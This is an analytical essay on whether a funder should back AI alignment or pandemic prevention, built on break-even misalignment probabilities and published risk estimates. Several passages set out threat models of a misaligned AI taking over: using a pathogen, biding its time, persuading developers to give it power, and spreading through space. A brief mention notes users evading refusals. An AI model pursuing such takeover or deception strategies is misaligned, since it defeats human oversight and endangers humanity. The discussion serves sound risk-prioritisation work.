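Nobody has a good estimate of this share. *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk, right*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to derive one from forecasts on Metaculus for several kinds of catastrophe, which added up to 132%. The writer treats the extra 32 points as a rough sign of overlap and guesses that half of the 27% for biology would also count as caused by AI. Almost half of the AI risk would then involve biology, which the writer finds suspiciously high. The extra points may only mean that different people answered different questions.

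If the share were half, the funder could give to pandemic prevention whatever the value of p. Some people think the share is even higher in the near term, because bioweapons already exist and alternatives such as molecular nanotechnology may be many decades away. A commenter on the forum question disagrees because he thinks a misaligned superintelligence could attack in so many ways that "patching one route seems irrelevant".

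His point matters because the funder needs the share of AI catastrophes that wouldn't happen at all without a pathogen. An AI that can't win with a pathogen might persuade its developer or a government to trust it with more power, or it might wait until it is more capable. If half the AIs that pandemic defences block would succeed another way, the useful share falls from 10% to 5%, and the break-even is 10.8%.

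But waiting is risky for the AI. People might discover its goals or replace it with a successor that doesn't share them. It may not know how to build a more capable successor that does, since it would have to solve the alignment problem itself. Closing off the easiest early attack could therefore give people more time. Suppose a quarter of AI takeovers have to happen early for such reasons, and a third of the early ones would use a pathogen. Then a twelfth of p comes from takeovers that use a pathogen, and the break-even is 12.1% before allowing for substitutes. A tenth seems a reasonable guess for that share, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

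Overlap also affects q. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team attributes most existential biological risk to indirect routes, such as a virus that kills so many people that the survivors can't rebuild industry, or an AI that uses biological weapons in a takeover.

If AI takeovers, which belong under p, made up half of the 1 in 30, q would be only 1 in 60. A funder who made only this change would get a break-even of 4.8%. But the pandemic grant still protects against the takeovers she moved to p, and counting that protection brings the break-even back to 9.6%. Whether she puts these catastrophes under p or q hardly affects the break-even, as long as she credits the grant for preventing them.

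### AI safeguards that prevent pandemics

An AI safety grant can also lower q. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND team's work on how AI agents could reduce the expertise someone needs to make a bioweapon. It also reports a proposal for tiered access that would let legitimate scientists use the biological datasets most open to misuse. Research that makes AI systems refuse dangerous requests more reliably has a similar purpose.

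Suppose the alignment grant removes half as large a fraction of q as it does of p. The pandemic grant's advantage on q is then 3 − 0.5, or 2.5. Substituting this for R lowers the break-even to 7.9%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear that many alignment techniques make misuse easier. If the grant does so, and raises q by the same amount, the break-even rises to 10.8%.

The effects in the two directions partly cancel. If pathogens account for a tenth of p and the alignment grant also helps against pandemics in this way, the break-even is 11.0%. A funder considering real proposals shouldn't count on the effects cancelling, because a respirator stockpile and a method for finding hidden goals differ greatly in how much they help with the other risk.

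### If AI removes most of the later pandemic risk

In many of the worlds where humanity survives AI, powerful AI systems will do what people want and could be very good at preventing pandemics. They might develop a treatment within days of the first case, or make society rich enough to pay for protections that nobody can afford now.

One such protection, Shulman suggests, is to give much of society the kind of isolation used in the highest-security laboratories. He guesses that, with years of warning about a particular threat, some rich countries could do this with today's technology. It would take most of their economic output, as in the Second World War, and no country would spend that much on a speculative danger. But if advanced AI and robotics made the world many times richer, countries might build such protections in advance.

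Suppose aligned AI would remove four fifths of the pandemic risk that otherwise remains this century. That risk falls from 1 in 30 to 1 in 150, the break-even odds become 3/149, and the break-even probability of misalignment falls from 9.4% to 2.0%. A funder who puts the probability of misalignment at 5% should then switch from pandemics to alignment.

She needs to check that her q doesn't already include this effect. Someone who estimates pandemic risk over a whole century has probably thought about how technology will change, and may have allowed for better defences. If so, dividing the estimate by five would count the help from AI twice.

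The 2.0% figure also depends on the assumption that the pandemic grant removes the same fraction of the early risk as of the whole century's risk. This overstates how much early risk a treaty would remove if it took thirty years to negotiate, and may understate how much a stockpile would remove if it were ready in two. The Coefficient Giving writer used to think that protection against the worst pathogens would have to wait for wealth from AI. The writer now thinks that existing respirators and air filters could protect a household even from mirror bacteria, and that protecting tens of millions of people might be feasible with today's philanthropic budgets. If so, the best pandemic grants can provide much of their protection before AI makes them unnecessary.

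### If AI raises the risk first

The early years could also become much more dangerous. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) presents this as an objection to building superintelligence quickly to save humanity from engineered pandemics. It raises the familiar worries that users find ways around AI systems' refusals and that at least one developer will probably have weak safeguards. But its main argument would hold even if every AI system refused every dangerous request.

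According to the post, nobody today understands biology well enough to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. Ordinary research will probably provide that knowledge within a hundred years. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, a malicious scientist could get that knowledge by 2036 just by reading published research. Governments would have much less time to notice the danger and respond.

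The size of this effect matters most to the funder. Suppose that a fifth of the original pandemic risk would come before aligned AI arrives if AI had no effect on risk in those early years, and that aligned AI removes the rest.

| AI multiplies the early pandemic risk by | q | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 150 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 50 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 1 in 30 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 15 | 17.6% |

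A fivefold increase in the early risk exactly offsets the later benefit. It is uncertain whether AI will raise the early risk that much, and commenters on the post dispute the argument. One points out that it assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the institutions that manage it. He notes that in cybersecurity, even a short head start lets defenders use a powerful AI model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Another thinks defence has a natural advantage in software but not in biology, where the target is the entire ecosystem. A third suggests steering AI towards monitoring and defence instead of only deciding how fast to develop it.

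One critic also challenges the claim that the necessary knowledge doesn't exist yet. He guesses that a state with about $100 million could have made a world-ending pathogen decades ago. If he is right, AI matters mainly because it helps smaller groups do what states have had no reason to do. On the other side, for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away reassured. Bioweapons are hard to make, and near-term AI may change that less than people expect. These practical difficulties are a good reason to doubt a tenfold increase in the next few years, but a weaker reason to doubt one over several decades.

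Another point in the post conflicts with the assumption that p and q are independent. The dangerous period for biology lasts from when AI starts to accelerate research until it can prevent attacks. A short period lowers pandemic risk but leaves people little time to solve alignment, so the worlds with the least pandemic risk have the most AI risk.

Correlation between the two risks matters only slightly at moderate probabilities. Suppose half of worlds have rapid AI progress, where p is 18% and q is 1%, and the other half have slow progress, where p is 2% and q is about 5.7%. Then p averages 10% and q averages 1 in 30. With an R of 3, alignment work is 3% better than pandemic work, compared with 7% if the risks were independent. Pandemic work gains because more of the pandemic risk falls in worlds that survive AI.

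### Undercutting and outweighing

Some people draw a much stronger conclusion from this, that AI makes work on any other cause nearly useless. They argue that AI will either solve the other problems or leave nobody alive to face them, and that even if neither happens, the world will change so much that today's plans will be out of date.

The formula already accounts for AI going badly through the factor (1 − p) in the pandemic gain. If p is 10%, this factor reduces the grant's value by only a tenth. The four-fifths reduction accounts for AI going well, and there are reasons not to make it much larger. An AI system might design an excellent respirator quickly, but someone still has to manufacture it, and a government has to buy it and persuade people to wear it. Unlike malaria control, pandemic prevention also has opponents who can use AI themselves. A terrorist group, for example, could use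 it to get around a new vaccine.

The claim about outdated plans applies to AI safety too, since a method for today's models may not work on their successors. Some pandemic work will even become more valuable. For example, controls on buying laboratory materials achieve little while few people know how to use the materials, but they matter a great deal once AI can supply the knowledge.

These replies show that pandemic prevention keeps some of its value despite AI, though AI safety can still outweigh it. With the grants in the running example and a p of 50%, the pandemic grant keeps half the value it would have if AI posed no danger, yet the alignment grant is almost ten times as good. But if p is 1% and aligned AI removes four fifths of q, the pandemic grant loses most of its value and is still about twice as good as the alignment grant.

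A more moderate claim, that AI takes away between 50% and 90% of the value of other work, is easier to use. Applied on top of the factor (1 − p), a 50% loss gives a break-even of 4.9%, and a 90% loss gives 1.0%. For someone who puts p at 3%, the comparison depends on which loss is closer to the truth, so a general statement that AI changes everything is not precise enough.

### If other civilisations could replace ours

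So far, extinction from a pandemic has counted as the same loss as a takeover by misaligned AI. Maxime Riché's Existence Neutrality Hypothesis gives a reason to treat them differently. If humanity dies out before spreading into space, other civilisations may eventually use most of the stars and galaxies it would have used. If those civilisations do about as much good with them as humanity would have, the loss is much smaller than people usually assume.

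Riché estimates other civilisations would recover at least 84% of these resources and conservatively assumes they would create 90% as much value from each unit. Multiplying the two gives about 75%, so human extinction would destroy only about a quarter of the value of humanity's future.

The discount doesn't apply to a misaligned AI that survives after taking over. Such an AI could spread through space and take resources that other civilisations would have used well. Riché counts this as "no extinction" and regards releasing a misaligned AI as strongly negative. The discount therefore cuts the pandemic grant's value by three quarters and leaves the alignment grant's value unchanged. The effective R falls from 3 to 0.75, and the break-even probability falls from 9.4% to 2.5%.

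Some misaligned AIs might destroy humanity but be unable to survive afterwards, for example because they still depended on people to run the power stations. The discount applies to these cases. If they make up half of p, the alignment grant loses some value too, and the break-even is about 4%.

A funder would be unwise to base a large budget on the 75% discount. Nobody has observed another civilisation, and the 84% depends partly on a disputed view about decision-making, in which a person's choice counts as evidence about what similar beings elsewhere will do. The other factor assumes that humanity is fairly typical. If human values are unusually good, the discount should be smaller. If humanity is unusually likely to build a misaligned AI that spreads through space, preventing human extinction could do harm. But a funder who gives the hypothesis some weight should lower her break-even. A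 25% discount, for instance, would lower it to 7.2%.

### Risks in later centuries

A catastrophe that humanity avoids this century could still happen in the next. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that this can drastically reduce the value of preventing one now.

In his simplest model, every century of human life is worth the same amount v, every century has the same risk r of extinction, and a grant affects only the current century. If humanity survives this century, its expected future, including this century, is worth v / r. At a risk of 20% per century, that is only five centuries' worth. A grant that removes a fraction x of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by x × r, so its value is

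x × r × (v / r) = x × v

Halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%, because a larger risk makes the grant more useful now but also shortens the future it protects. Either reduction is worth at most half a century of human life. If each century is worth more than the last, a higher risk estimate makes the grant less valuable. With steady linear growth, the value is x × v / r, so someone who thinks the risk is ten times as high should value the same fractional reduction a tenth as much.

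The way to avoid this result is to suppose that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period that will soon end. Thorstad considers a 20% risk per century that lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries of human life in that case. If the dangerous period instead lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth only about a tenth of a century.

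These differences matter greatly to someone choosing between existential risk and, say, poverty, but they don't affect the choice between alignment and pandemics if both grants change only this century's risks. Both grants then protect the same future, so the funder multiplies both gains by the same number, which cancels when she compares them.

The value of the future no longer cancels out of the comparison when one grant's benefits last longer than the other's. Suppose a pandemic grant pays to set up an institution that removes the same fraction of pandemic risk in the next century as in this one, while the alignment grant helps only in this century. If p and q stay the same, the pandemic grant is worth almost twice as much as before, and the break-even rises to about 16%. If the alignment grant lasts two centuries instead, the break-even falls to about 5%. Respirators need replacing, but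 an alignment method that every later AI system inherits might last much longer than two centuries.

The break-even also changes if aligned AI ends the dangerous period, perhaps by helping a single authority manage all the remaining risks. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. If alignment research prevents a catastrophe, the survivors have aligned AI, whereas the survivors of a prevented pandemic may live in a world that never builds powerful AI and still faces all the later risks. If half of the worlds that survive AI are like this, and their futures are worth a tenth as much as those with aligned AI, the pandemic grant keeps 55% of its value and the break-even is 5.4%.

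### Counting only people now alive

If the future is as short as in Thorstad's pessimistic cases, or if the funder gives no weight to people who don't exist yet, the years people live before an AI catastrophe matter. A pandemic next year would take those years from the people it killed, even if AI would have killed everyone a decade later.

Suppose only people now alive count, and they will live a quarter of their remaining life-years before any AI catastrophe. If they have about forty years left on average, the catastrophe comes roughly ten years from now. Preventing it saves the other three quarters. Suppose also that an existential pandemic would strike at the start and kill everyone. Preventing the pandemic saves all the remaining life-years if humanity survives AI and a quarter of them if it doesn't, which averages

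(1 − p) + p / 4 = 1 − 3p / 4

On the S-shaped curve, where K takes the place of R, the two gains as fractions of all remaining life-years are

alignment gain = s × p × (1 − p) × (1 − q) × 3/4

pandemic gain = K × s × q × (1 − q) × (1 − 3p / 4)

With K at 3 and q at 1 in 30, K × q is a tenth. Setting the gains equal, cancelling s and (1 − q), and multiplying by 4 gives

3p × (1 − p) = (4 − 3p) / 10

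which rearranges to

3p² − 3.3p + 0.4 = 0

This has two solutions, about 13.9% and 96.1%. Pandemic work is better below the first or above the second. The table uses an s of 1 in 100,000 and gives the gains in ten-millionths of all remaining life-years.

| p | Alignment gain | Pandemic gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| 13.9% | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| 96.1% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
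| 99% | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The lower break-even rises from 10% to 13.9% because the AI catastrophe now does less harm than the pandemic. The upper break-even appears because the pandemic grant now keeps some value as p approaches 100%. Even if AI will certainly kill everyone, preventing the pandemic still gives people ten more years. This is the only case in which the pessimist's instinct to fund something that can still work is correct without any special assumption about alignment research.

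Both break-even probabilities depend on when the AI catastrophe would come. They are 11.3% and 98.7% if people would live a tenth of their remaining life-years first, and 23.0% and 87.0% if they would live half. Someone who expects dangerous AI very soon has less reason to care about what happens before it arrives.

A funder who counts only people now alive should also count pandemics that leave most of humanity alive. By her count, an outbreak that kills a tenth of the world's population is about a tenth as bad as extinction, and it is far more likely. If preventing lesser pandemics raises the pandemic grant's value by half, pandemic work is better when the probability of misalignment is below 21.4% or above 93.6%.

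## Allowing for uncertainty about the misalignment probability

A funder rarely believes in a single value of p. She may think it is probably about 5% but could be 50%. Choosing the grant that is more likely to be better ignores how much better each grant would be at the values of p that favor it.

Suppose she gives 80% credence to a p of 5% and 20% to a p of 50%, with R at 3 and q at 1 in 30. Pandemic work is the better choice if p is 5%, so she is 80% sure that it is better. But in that case it adds only 4.7 more chances in 10 million than alignment work does, whereas alignment work adds 43.3 more in 10 million if p is 50%. Averaged over both possibilities, the alignment grant adds 13.5 chances in 10 million and the pandemic grant adds 8.6, so she should choose alignment.

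She would have got the same two numbers by using her mean p, 14%. When each grant removes a fixed fraction of its risk, the alignment gain is proportional to p and the pandemic gain to 1 − p. Both gains are then linear in p, so the average of each depends only on the mean of p.

### Why spread lowers the value of alignment work

The S-shaped curve is different because alignment work has the most effect when p is near the middle. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, explains this with a city council that has even odds of passing a bill. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying them could change the result. The odds could also be even because the councillors will follow a mayor who has already made up his mind, and the campaigner doesn't know which way. In that case, lobbying probably won't achieve much.

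On the curve, the alignment gain is proportional to p × (1 − p), or p − p². Let m be the mean of p and V its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The average of p² is m² + V, so the average gains are

alignment gain = s × (m × (1 − m) − V) × (1 − q)

pandemic gain = K × s × q × (1 − q) × (1 − m)

The variance appears only in the alignment gain. Dividing both by s × (1 − q) × (1 − m) shows that alignment is better when

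m − V / (1 − m) > K × q

The left side is the single value of p that would give the same ranking as the whole distribution. If the funder gives equal credence to 1% and 50%, her mean is 25.5%. Both values are 24.5 points from the mean, so V is 0.245², or 0.060. Dividing V by 0.745 gives 0.081, and subtracting that from the mean leaves 17.4%.

With K at 6 and q at 1 in 30, the break-even is 20%. Her mean of 25.5% is above it and favours alignment, but 17.4% is below it and favours pandemic work. The gains, with s at 1 in 100,000, show which is right:

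| p | Alignment gain (chances in 10 million) | Pandemic gain (chances in 10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 19.1 |
| 50% | 24.2 | 9.7 |
| Average of the two rows | 12.6 | 14.4 |
| If p were certainly 25.5% | 18.4 | 14.4 |

The 17.4% is also the average value of p she should expect if humanity survives AI, which is the only case in which pandemic work matters. About two thirds of her estimated chance of survival comes from the possibility that p is 1%, and the other third from the possibility that p is 50%. Averaging 1% and 50% with those weights gives roughly 17.4%.

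More extreme spreads matter much more. All of these have a mean of 25.5%:

| Possible values of p | Ranks like a p of | Alignment is better if K is below |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5% for certain | 25.5% | 7.7 |
| 15% or 36%, equally likely | 24.0% | 7.2 |
| 1% or 50%, equally likely | 17.4% | 5.2 |
| 1% (three chances in four) or 99% (one in four) | 1.3% | 0.4 |

In the last row, AI is almost certainly safe or almost certainly fatal, so alignment work can hardly change anything. If p could only be 0% or 100%, the alignment gain would be zero.

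The variance formula works for lumpy distributions as well as smooth ones, as these examples show. This matters because a commenter on *Is flourishing predetermined?*, a summary of Forethought's article, thought the real possibilities were "lumpier" than the model's smooth curves. Forethought estimates that uncertainty removes about 60% of the value of trying to make the future extremely good, but guesses that it removes less of the value of ensuring survival. Nuclear near misses, for example, are evidence that survival was not guaranteed. For the funder split between 1% and 50%, uncertainty removes 32% of the alignment gain.

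### What the spread has to describe

The subtraction is correct only if the different values of p belong to different states of the world and alignment work helps more in some of those states than in others. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes such states, building on the AI company Anthropic's picture of a range from very easy to impossible alignment. The funder doesn't know where the world is on this range, and her grant can't change where it is.

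The formula also assumes that a grant lowers the odds of catastrophe by the same fraction s in every state. This may not hold in the worlds that *Different senses of alignment by default* calls "intractable", where governments have to stop or slow AI development to prevent a catastrophe. In those worlds, a research grant might have a much smaller s than a treaty campaign would.

Small differences in s can change the answer. If the alignment grant is 15% more effective at lowering the odds when p is 50% than when p is 1%, its average gain equals the pandemic grant's. If s varies with p, the funder should calculate the gain in each state and average the results instead of using the variance formula.

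She shouldn't subtract the variance if her estimate of a grant's effect already accounts for her uncertainty about difficulty. Suppose she estimates, with that uncertainty included, that the grant lowers her overall chance of catastrophe by 1 part in 100,000. Learning that one forecaster says 1% and another says 50% doesn't change this estimate, provided the mean stays at 25.5%. Subtracting the variance would count the same uncertainty twice. Without that subtraction, she should choose alignment when K is 6.

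The curve built earlier from the distribution of alignment difficulty is an example, because the grant values on it are already averaged over the easy and hard cases.

Jonas Moss reaches a compatible result in *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*. He finds that uncertainty changes little if the different risks are independent, because one can replace each quantity with its average. But he means the average reduction in risk, which on the S-shaped curve differs from the reduction at the average p.

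### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, was an early attempt to treat p as a distribution. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probabilities of six steps, adapted from a report by Joe Carlsmith, that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause an existential catastrophe. One was that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive to use. Another was that an AI with the power to do a lot of damage would disempower nearly everyone.

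Multiplying the respondents' average answers gives 18.7%. Bates instead picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why nobody has found alien civilisations.

About half of his simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The arithmetic mean was about 9.65%, but his headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. That figure is the nth root of the product of all n odds, converted back into a probability.

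Many worlds end up with a low probability because a single low answer is enough to make the product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft lists the essay among the third-prize winners but notes that the judges don't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

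The 1.6% is the wrong number for choosing a grant, because a grant's expected value depends on the arithmetic mean of the possible probabilities. A commenter on *'Dissolving' AI Risk* illustrates this with a bet that pays $80 if an event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't, when the event's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. Using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of about 9%, would wrongly suggest that the bet loses money on average.

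Bates replied that people should look at the whole distribution rather than any single average. He compared acting on a mean to ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per customer. This is a good warning against putting the mean of p into a nonlinear gain formula. But the funder has to make her grant before she knows which world she is in, so she still has to take an average, and she should average the gain rather than p.

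The random mixing of answers is a bigger problem. Suppose Aida gives 10% for all six steps and Bjorn gives 99% for all six. Aida's overall estimate is one in a million and Bjorn's is about 94%, so their mean is 47%. Bates's method would mix their answers and give a mean of only 2.6%, because most simulations would include several of Aida's low numbers. When Bates kept each real respondent's answers together, the mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%. He acknowledged that correlation was the essay's biggest limitation but thought an error of this size didn't invalidate a result about orders of magnitude.

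The headline figure also depends heavily on a few optimistic answers: dropping the lowest 10% raised it from 1.6% to about 7%. Other commenters objected to the six-step structure because it leaves out routes to catastrophe that skip some of the steps. One showed that multiplying six random numbers between 10% and 90%, chosen without any information about AI, typically gives about 1.5%.

The most important objection for the funder is that disagreement between people isn't the same as a spread over states of the world. One commenter imagines two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. One thinks something like a coin flip in 2040 will decide the outcome. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Both would give the survey the same answer, even though alignment work may be worth far more if one of them is right than if the other is.

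Another commenter makes the point with urns. Suppose there is a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. This could be described as a 10% chance of getting an urn with a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of getting one with a 0.1% risk. If safety work can only change the draw from the urn, it can do very little. If it can lower the chance of getting the high-risk urn by the same fraction, it is about 50 times as valuable. The low-risk urn might represent a world in which only well-resourced companies with safety teams can build advanced AI, and policy might make that world more likely.

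Bates's distribution therefore doesn't show how much to subtract for variance. Even if each simulated world were a real state, the correction might be modest. A rough version of his results gives half the worlds a probability of 1%, another 45% of them a probability of 13%, and the remaining 5% a probability of 65%. The mean is 9.6%, and on the S-shaped curve this distribution ranks the same as a known probability of 7.4%.

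He also advises funders to spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and this advice holds up better than the 1.6% figure. In the example with 1% and 50%, the funder's best option without more information is a pandemic grant, which adds 14.4 chances in 10 million. If she could first learn which probability is correct, she would fund pandemic work at 1% and alignment work at 50%, adding an average of 21.7. Learning this would be worthwhile even if it used up nearly a third of her money. Real research would be worth less because its answer would be less certain.

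### Means and medians

Surveys usually report the median, the middle answer when all are put in order, which is a poor input because it ignores how far away the other answers are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. Suppose 12 people in a group of that size say 0.1% and 10 say 20%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 9.1%. If two of the sceptics switch to 20%, the median rises to 20%, while the mean rises only to 11.0%.

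With R at 3 and a break-even of 9.4%, the first median strongly favours pandemic work and the second strongly favours alignment. Judged by the means, the two grants are about equally good in both cases, which is a much more sensible result if each respondent is equally likely to be right.

People often use medians because a few careless answers can distort a mean. If 99 people say 0.1% and one says 100%, the mean is 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from one person. Bates's respondents wrote the same probability as "50%", "50" or "0.5", and he had to correct these entries. The funder should look at the individual answers and decide how much weight each deserves before averaging them.

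There is also a reasonable case for using the geometric mean of the odds to combine the estimates of experts who have studied the same evidence. If three experts give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10, this method gives a probability of about 1%, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 3.4%. One of Bates's critics accepts the method for this purpose. But once the funder has settled on her own credences, including any doubt about which expert is right, she should take the arithmetic mean of the probabilities she still considers possible, weighted by those credences.

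She should treat q the same way. If Ord's 1 in 30 could as easily be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, the median is still 1 in 30, but the mean is 4.8%. With an R of 3 and fixed fractions, the break-even rises from 9.4% to 13.1%. Using a mean for p and a median for q would bias the comparison toward alignment.

### Dividing a budget

Uncertainty about R needs similar care. Averaging R can give the wrong answer, so the funder has to average g and f (the fraction of AI risk the alignment grant removes) separately, then divide the average g by the average f. Suppose p is 15% and R is equally likely to be 1 or 10. If she knows f, then g is equally likely to be f or 10 × f. It averages 5.5 × f, so the break-even is 15.9% and pandemic work is slightly better. If she instead knows g, then f is equally likely to be g or a tenth of g. It averages 0.55 × g, so the effective R is 1.8, the break-even is 5.9%, and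 alignment is almost three times as good.

This uncertainty doesn't justify splitting the million dollars, because giving half to each cause would produce the average of the two gains, which is lower than the larger one. In the example with 1% and 50%, she would be more certain of having funded the right cause, but she would add only 13.5 chances in 10 million that humanity keeps its future, instead of 14.4.

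A large budget is different if returns fall as more money is spent, which doesn't always happen. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing rubbish from a backyard, where each dollar spent removes about as much as the last. With returns like that, even a billionaire should put everything into the better cause until she has solved the problem or substantially changed the risks. Research and preparedness are more likely than rubbish removal to run out of good projects.

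Suppose returns are logarithmic, h is the same for both causes, and AI safety spending is $1.8 billion. The funder isn't sure whether relevant pandemic spending is $200 million (R = 9) or $1.5 billion (R = 1.2). If the two cases are equally likely, she can use the average R of 5.1, because only g varies between them. The break-even probability is then 15.0%.

If her p is 12%, her first dollar should go to pandemic work. But much of that dollar's expected value comes from the possibility that the field is tiny, and returns in a tiny field fall quickly as funding grows. After about $65 million, the average R falls to 4 and the two causes are equally good. A foundation with $500 million should therefore give roughly $130 million to pandemic work and $370 million to AI safety, if other funders don't change their plans. AI safety gets more because it is the larger field in this example, so its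 returns fall more slowly.

The donor with $1 million is still at the beginning of that process, so she should give all of it to pandemic prevention. If the foundation gives its $130 million first, she should redo the comparison with the new totals.

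## Where Ord's and other published estimates fall

People who publish estimates of p and q rarely publish an R to go with them. The funder can still work out how large R would have to be for the two grants to be equal, and then ask whether pandemic work's advantage is really that large. Rearranging the break-even rule gives this required ratio:

required ratio = odds of p / odds of q

She should choose pandemic prevention if her own R is higher than the required ratio, and alignment if it is lower. The defensible range for R was about 1 to 10, with 3 in the middle, so for any R in that range, a required ratio above 10 favours alignment and one below 1 favours pandemic prevention.

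The formula assumes fixed fractions. On the S-shaped curve, K replaces R and the required ratio is p / q. On the steeper version, where AI companies apply less safety research when p is higher, the required ratio is p × (1 − p) / q.

p and q have to cover the same years and outcomes before they can be compared. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider P(doom) over a few thousand years and count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as doom. Over thirty centuries, a pandemic risk of 1 in 30 per century adds up to about 64%, and the odds are 51 times those for a single century. Pairing a P(doom) for that period with Ord's single-century q would therefore make the required ratio 51 times too high.

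### Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These probabilities are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 29, so the required ratio is 29/9, or about 3.2. The ratio is 3.0 on the S-shaped curve and 2.7 on the steeper one.

These are very close to the middle value of R. With an R of 3 and fixed fractions, alignment is 7% better. With a K of 3, the two grants tie on the S-shaped curve, and pandemic prevention is 11% better on the steeper one. Ord thinks AI is the larger risk, but a modest advantage in tractability is enough to make pandemic prevention the better grant.

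The uncertainty in Ord's estimates matters more than the choice of curve. The caption to his table, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, says that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The required ratio is 0.3 if p is three times lower and q three times higher, and 38 if p is three times higher and q three times lower. Even if q is exactly right, an error of this size in p could put the ratio anywhere from 1 to 12.

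Michael Aird, who wrote the post, finds a factor of 3 surprisingly precise for this subject. He thinks uncertainty of orders of magnitude may be appropriate even after years of research. A commenter suggests the factor reflects rounding, since a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of about 3.2. On that scale, 1 in 10 and 1 in 30 are barely distinguishable.

Aird also can't tell what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only systems that don't try to do what their operators want, or it might also include systems that try but make a catastrophic mistake and systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator. Ord's chapter concentrates on an AI that seizes control but also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future that AI controls. If misuse makes up half of the 1 in 10, p is 5% and the required ratio is 1.5. If the estimate covers only sudden seizures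 of control, p should be higher than 10%, because a slow slide towards goals nobody intended also counts as misalignment.

Ord returned to his risk estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave on 4 February 2024. He says the estimates are rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and that none of the risks has changed by that much. He thinks the risk from climate change has fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons has risen. For pandemics and AI, he sees many changes but no clear overall direction.

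On pandemics, Ord was encouraged that several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected the first to take at least two. But he was disappointed by how little governments spent on preparing for the next pandemic, and researchers kept making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. On AI, he welcomed the new interest from governments but worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He thought the shift from game-playing agents to language models had mixed effects. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human values and are not inherently agents, but he expected people to build agents out of them. Companies have since done so, which makes it less reassuring that the models are not inherently agents. A funder who doubles p to 20% for this reason gets a required ratio of about 7.

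The talk may affect R more than p or q. Ord is excited about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens. Both work against a wide range of diseases, require little of the public and give an attacker no new weapons. These are reasons to think pandemic grants can remove a larger fraction of the risk. If governments aren't paying for such work, there may also be better opportunities for the next dollar. Someone who accepts everything Ord said could therefore become more inclined to fund pandemic prevention without changing p or q.

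### Fodor's case for much lower risks

James Fodor thinks Ord greatly overstates both risks. He puts the chance over the next century at 0.05% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI and 0.0002% for extinction by an engineered pandemic, according to Aird's (2020) database of published estimates.

Fodor gets the pandemic figure by multiplying five guesses. He gives a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible, a 10% chance that people could make one within a century, and a 20% chance that someone would then make and release it. He also gives a 10% chance that public policy would fail in every major country, and a 10% chance that medicine would fail to respond in time. He chooses 1% for the first guess mainly because such a pathogen would need an extraordinary combination of properties. Even the deadliest diseases that spread readily between people leave some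 survivors, and changing one property of a pathogen tends to affect the others.

For AI, he gives a 50% chance that human-level general AI arrives within the century, then a 10% chance that it gains the power to dominate humanity, 10% that it has a reason to, and 10% that it destroys humanity or keeps control permanently. He doubts that intelligence alone brings power, because Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their generation and rose by taking over existing organisations and winning people's loyalty. He also doubts that an AI would necessarily try to maximise anything, or that its goals would stay fixed for ever once it was in charge.

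Fodor's p is 200 times lower than Ord's, but his required ratio of 250 is far more favourable to alignment because his q is almost 17,000 times lower than Ord's. Part of this gap arises because his AI figure includes permanent domination, while his pandemic figure excludes any collapse short of extinction.

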